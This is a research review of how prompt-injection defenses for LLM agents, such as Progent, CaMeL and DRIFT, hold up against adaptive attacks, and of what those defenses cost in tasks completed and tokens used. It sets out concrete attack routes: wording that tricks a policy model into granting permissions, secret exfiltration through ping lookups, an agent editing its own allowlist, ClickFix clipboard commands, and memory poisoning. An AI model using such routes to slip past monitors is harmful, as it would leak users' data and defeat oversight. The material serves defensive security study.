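Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defenses by adapting their attacks, but those defenses acted on the model or the text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adaptive attacks also break defenses that check an agent's actions from outside the model. It compares several such systems on paper, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, but attacks only Progent.

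The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every injected task in that setting, and ran each pair three times. The adaptive attack targeted the language model that revises Progent's policy during a task. It described the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorized, so that the model would add a permission for it.

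| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording, which they chose to reassure the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The low average success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often. They dismiss the 1.8-point rise as within one standard deviation, but the larger of the two standard deviations is 1.3 points. Still, the rise amounts to only eight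 successes instead of four in 216 trials. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored the injected instructions even without a defense.

None of the remaining successes seems to have violated a proved property. Progent blocks every call that its policy doesn't allow, so unless the monitor had a bug, each successful attack used a call that the policy allowed at the time. Either the first policy was too loose or the model loosened it later. Shi and colleagues' theorem limits how permissions grow between approvals, but this test let the policy model add permissions, so the theorem gave no protection. Narisetty and colleagues didn't sort the successes by cause. They also postponed testing the most natural attack, which reaches its goal using only calls the policy already allows.

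Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AutoDojo*, with ten defenses and five main models. A language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds. It is given only the injection's success rate, not which defense is in use. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the revisions raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from 0 to 28.0 percent. Against DRIFT, which derives constraints from the user's request but uses a language model to judge later deviations, the rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. Against Progent, it stayed at 7.7 percent.

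CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, though Ma and colleagues note that its resistance to reworded injections depends on correct policies.

They also found that attacks succeed most often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With no defense, 87.5 percent of attacks on such requests succeeded, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two kinds of more precise request. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11 percent for all three kinds. One reason is that their policies for open-ended requests often allow only tools that read data, which also prevents the agent from doing most of what is on a to-do list.

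### What isolation costs

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. They also reported that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues collected these figures. Providers charge by the token, so a request that would cost ten cents without CaMeL costs about 28 cents with it. CaMeL did worse in later tests by other researchers. In Garby and colleagues' banking test, it completed 37.5 percent of tasks with its checks on, and in *AutoDojo* it had the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

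Progent reduced task success by at most seven percentage points in *AutoDojo*. In the test with the small Qwen model, it reduced task success by 18 points and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and reconsidered it around each tool call. Checking the rules takes almost no time; Wu and colleagues' solver, for example, took less than a millisecond per decision. Writing a fixed policy by hand therefore avoids most of the delay and expense, but takes work from the developer.

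Few of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, so *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. The average task takes seven steps and uses three applications.

| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
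|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The completion rates are for runs without an attack.)

CaMeL's failure to complete any task follows almost directly from the benchmark's design, because CaMeL fixes its program in advance and every task has a step that nobody could foresee. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the usual way of handling an unexpected step. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero means little here, because an agent that completes nothing is also hard to exploit. Progent failed because its policy model, with more than 30 tools to choose from, made mistakes that accumulated until the policy blocked nearly every useful tool.

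The best result for a defended agent came from Meta's SecAlign model, which is trained to resist injection but has no guarantee. It completed 55 percent of tasks, and about 9 percent of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training more practical than the isolation designs, but they used only one stock attack. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model 96 percent of the time.

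Moving a design to new tools also takes work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tests defenses on two benchmarks but runs CaMeL on only one, because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies didn't fit the other's setup. A company that adopts CaMeL would have to write policies for its own tools.

How much this would affect Maria depends on what she asks for. Summarizing mail and answering customers are mostly like AgentDojo's tasks, while a request such as "Sort out whatever the tax office wants" is closer to those in *AgentDyn*.

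### When every screen is untrusted

An agent that operates a browser has to read pages that strangers wrote, which is why Foerster and colleagues' isolated planner had to prepare about 40 branches per plan. Such an agent is also hard to check with a runtime monitor, because its calls are actions such as "click here" or "press these keys". Nobody can write a useful rule in those terms, since the same click may open a menu on one page and send money on another.

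*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and comment on it, and it should have no other access to the user's account. A system called ceLLMate makes such a rule possible by checking HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks to post the comment, GitLab receives a request to add a comment to issue 745, so a monitor can allow that request and block one that changes the account settings.

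This requires the website's developers to describe what each request does. Deriving the right rule automatically from the user's sentence is an open problem. On a desktop, many programs act without contacting a website, so there may be no request to check.

An attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, shows what such a rule would have to stop. A user asked the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, a site similar to GitLab. The issue led the agent to the attacker's page, which told it to open a settings page on another site where the user was logged in, copy the user's personal details, and paste them into a text box. The attacker's page captured the text immediately. People want a browser agent to be able to open pages, copy, and paste. Restricting the agent to GitHub's servers would have prevented the leak, but the user would have to approve every other site a task needs.

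In another attack, called AI ClickFix, a web page had instructions for a desktop agent to click a button that secretly copied a command to the clipboard. The next instructions were to open a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer) and paste. A fence of the kind Dongol studied would prevent this by blocking access to the terminal once the agent had read an outside page. It would also prevent the agent from following a genuine installation guide.

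### Assumptions that failed

Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on real agents, several of which succeeded because the product didn't meet a condition that a proof would have required.

The proof about Maria's address list assumes that an attacker can't edit the list. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, kept its list of commands that it could run without asking in a settings file that it could change. An injected instruction led Amp to add a command to the list, and Amp then ran it without approval. A monitor that enforced the list perfectly would have allowed the command, because it was on the list by then.

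The proof also assumes that the monitor covers every way data can leave the system. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact an unknown computer, but it exempted `ping`, which checks whether a computer responds. To reach a computer by name, `ping` first looks up the name, and the lookup can go to a server run by the domain's owner. An injection made the agent read a secret key and ping an address with the key in its name, which put the key in the attacker's log. Devin, another programming agent, had a tool for exposing a program on its machine to the internet for testing. An injection made it start a web server for its entire file system and use the tool to make that server public. Fred Schneider had warned that bans on sending run into this problem, since neither tool looks like a way to send a message.

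Even displaying text can leak data. Some command-line programs print a model's answer straight to the terminal, and terminals treat certain character sequences as commands. Hostile text in the answer could change the clipboard or trigger a lookup that carries data out.

Memory causes a deeper problem because Dongol's fence theorem requires each new session to start without anything the model retained from untrusted text, while products such as ChatGPT deliberately remember things between conversations. After the SpAIware attack, OpenAI added a check on which web addresses ChatGPT may contact, which makes leaks harder but doesn't keep hostile text out of the memory. If a designer instead treats the memory as untrusted, as Dongol's model requires, and the software loads it at the start of every conversation, the fence applies immediately and the agent can never use the tools that the fence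 withdraws. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a general trade-off in which persistent memory and a free choice of tools make an agent more useful but give attackers more ways in.

The fence theorem also requires refusals to be invisible to the attacker. Suppose a plan stops when the monitor refuses a call, and one of its later steps would have loaded a page from the attacker's server. If the request never comes, the attacker can infer that the plan stopped, and if the refusal depended on a secret, he learns something about the secret. The CaMeL paper demonstrates a leak through errors in its own system. Hiding refusals completely is difficult in a product, because the agent needs an error message to try something else and the user wants to know why the task failed.

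Many designs ask the user to decide when the rules don't settle a case. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, normally asks before it uses outside tools. An attack through a malicious entry in Jira, a work-tracking system, could steal passwords and keys from the user's computer, but only if the user had turned off these requests for approval. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get too many. They don't measure it, but it could explain why settings that skip the requests are popular.

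### Can the trusted software be verified?

Every guarantee about an agent assumes that the monitor or interpreter has no serious bugs. Until recently, few developers had the resources to prove that. The standard example of the effort involved is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program code.

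In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had tests that feed them random inputs to try to crash them. Claude turned these tests into statements and proved them for every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and notes that the proofs assume a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

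The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid step a model produces.

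However, the 20 person-years spent on seL4 produced a stronger result. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while the proofs for the 123 libraries show that the tested functions don't crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks. A monitor could approve every tool call without crashing, so Maria needs a proof that hers blocks every email to an address outside *L*.

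Such proofs are becoming easier to produce too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. It wrote an interpreter for part of Python and used Verus, a verification tool, on it. CaMeL relies on this kind of interpreter, but a proof for CaMeL would have to cover its tags as well.

Most servers use x86 processors instead of RISC-V, and x86 is harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, published a week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, including the standard library it uses. The proof is about the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

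The software around language models could benefit from this attention. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including fixes for errors that appear only when operations happen in certain orders. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but note that it doesn't show the remaining code is correct. They add that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck.

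The attacks on real agents support them. Amp's editable list, the exemption for `ping` and Devin's publishing tool were all bad decisions about what to allow, and a fully verified monitor would still have enforced them. A small firm could now prove that Maria's address check works, but somebody still has to find every other way that data can leave her computer.

### What developers say and what they ship

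Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as stating that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view when he compared prompt injection with SQL injection.

A low attack success rate isn't enough if attackers can keep trying. In Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time, so some test cases must be much harder to break than others. The average therefore understates the risk to users whose cases are easier to break. Newer models may have lower rates, but a measured rate doesn't guarantee an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed.

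Developers have therefore added restrictions outside the model, though few besides Microsoft's experimental FIDES feature come with a proof. Claude Code and Cursor ask for approval before certain actions. OpenAI's address check for ChatGPT resembles Maria's list, but ChatGPT must also be able to visit pages nobody has listed. Christodorescu and colleagues note that nobody can list every safe web address, and that software often relies on a classifier to decide whether to trust a page.
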